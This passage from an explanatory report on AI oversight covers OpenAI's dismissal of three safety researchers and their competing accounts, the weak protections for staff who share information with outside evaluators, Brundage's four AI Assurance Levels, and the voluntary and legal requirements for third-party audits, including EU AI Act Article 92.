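In October, between the pledge and the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the July investigation. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). The Associated Press quoted the company as denying that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

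The researchers set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their three cases differ:

- **Korbak** says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood, while the company was still writing rules for an investigation without precedent. By his account, reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR.
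- **Balesni** was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. By his own account, which Koch reports, OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked OpenAI to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

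They also deny having leaked information about new model designs to the press. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Koch and his co-authors treat the case as proof that companies can't police themselves, but their job is to support whistleblowers, so they are hardly neutral. Both sides could also be partly right, since an employee can act in good faith and still break a rule about sharing information.

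If Wang's account is accurate, access that expired automatically when the recruiting ended would have prevented the mistake.

Employees who work with outside evaluators have to talk to them, but almost everything worth telling them is confidential. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns protects reports to government agencies and distinguishes them from revealing trade secrets, but METR is an outside evaluator, not a government agency. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it, but it doesn't mention evaluators either. A researcher may therefore have no protection after telling METR too much, yet withholding too much may ruin the investigation.

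Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. For each evaluator, the company could give staff a written list of what they can share without asking, and name someone to answer other questions within a day. Staff could then prove that they had kept to the list or acted on a written answer. If someone ignored the list, the company could also discipline them without appearing to punish cooperation.

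### How much assurance, and who requires it

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to make audits easier to compare. At level one, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and accept much of the company's information without verifying it. At level four, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a baseline for frontier developers and level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

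On this scale, the July investigation and the OpenAI pilots probably belong at the first level, because OpenAI selects most of what the evaluators see. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to the second, since its staff can use internal tools to look for evidence themselves. None of these arrangements is close to the fourth level. A determined company that controls the evaluators' laptops, accounts and records could hide something from them.

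Most of the pressure to admit evaluators comes from promises:

| Source | Force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Hiring an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Independent outside evaluations of models with the most serious risks, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Disclosing how far outside evaluators were involved |
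| New York's RAISE Act | Law, taking effect in January 2027 | Publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours |

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to the Accord's deadline, according to Reuters. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", as Koch notes, which means nobody can sue a company for breaking them. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four pilots as meeting its commitments under the Accord. If they do, a company can comply by inviting an evaluator to examine one part of its work for six weeks.

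The EU code is more specific, but it lets companies skip outside evaluation if a model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Neither state law, as enacted in 2025, requires a company to give an auditor access. A California developer that used no outside evaluators would have to disclose this, and the embarrassment may lead it to hire some.

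Only the EU's AI Act provides for access that a company can't refuse. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can use this power to judge compliance when the information it has requested from the company isn't enough, or to investigate serious risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.
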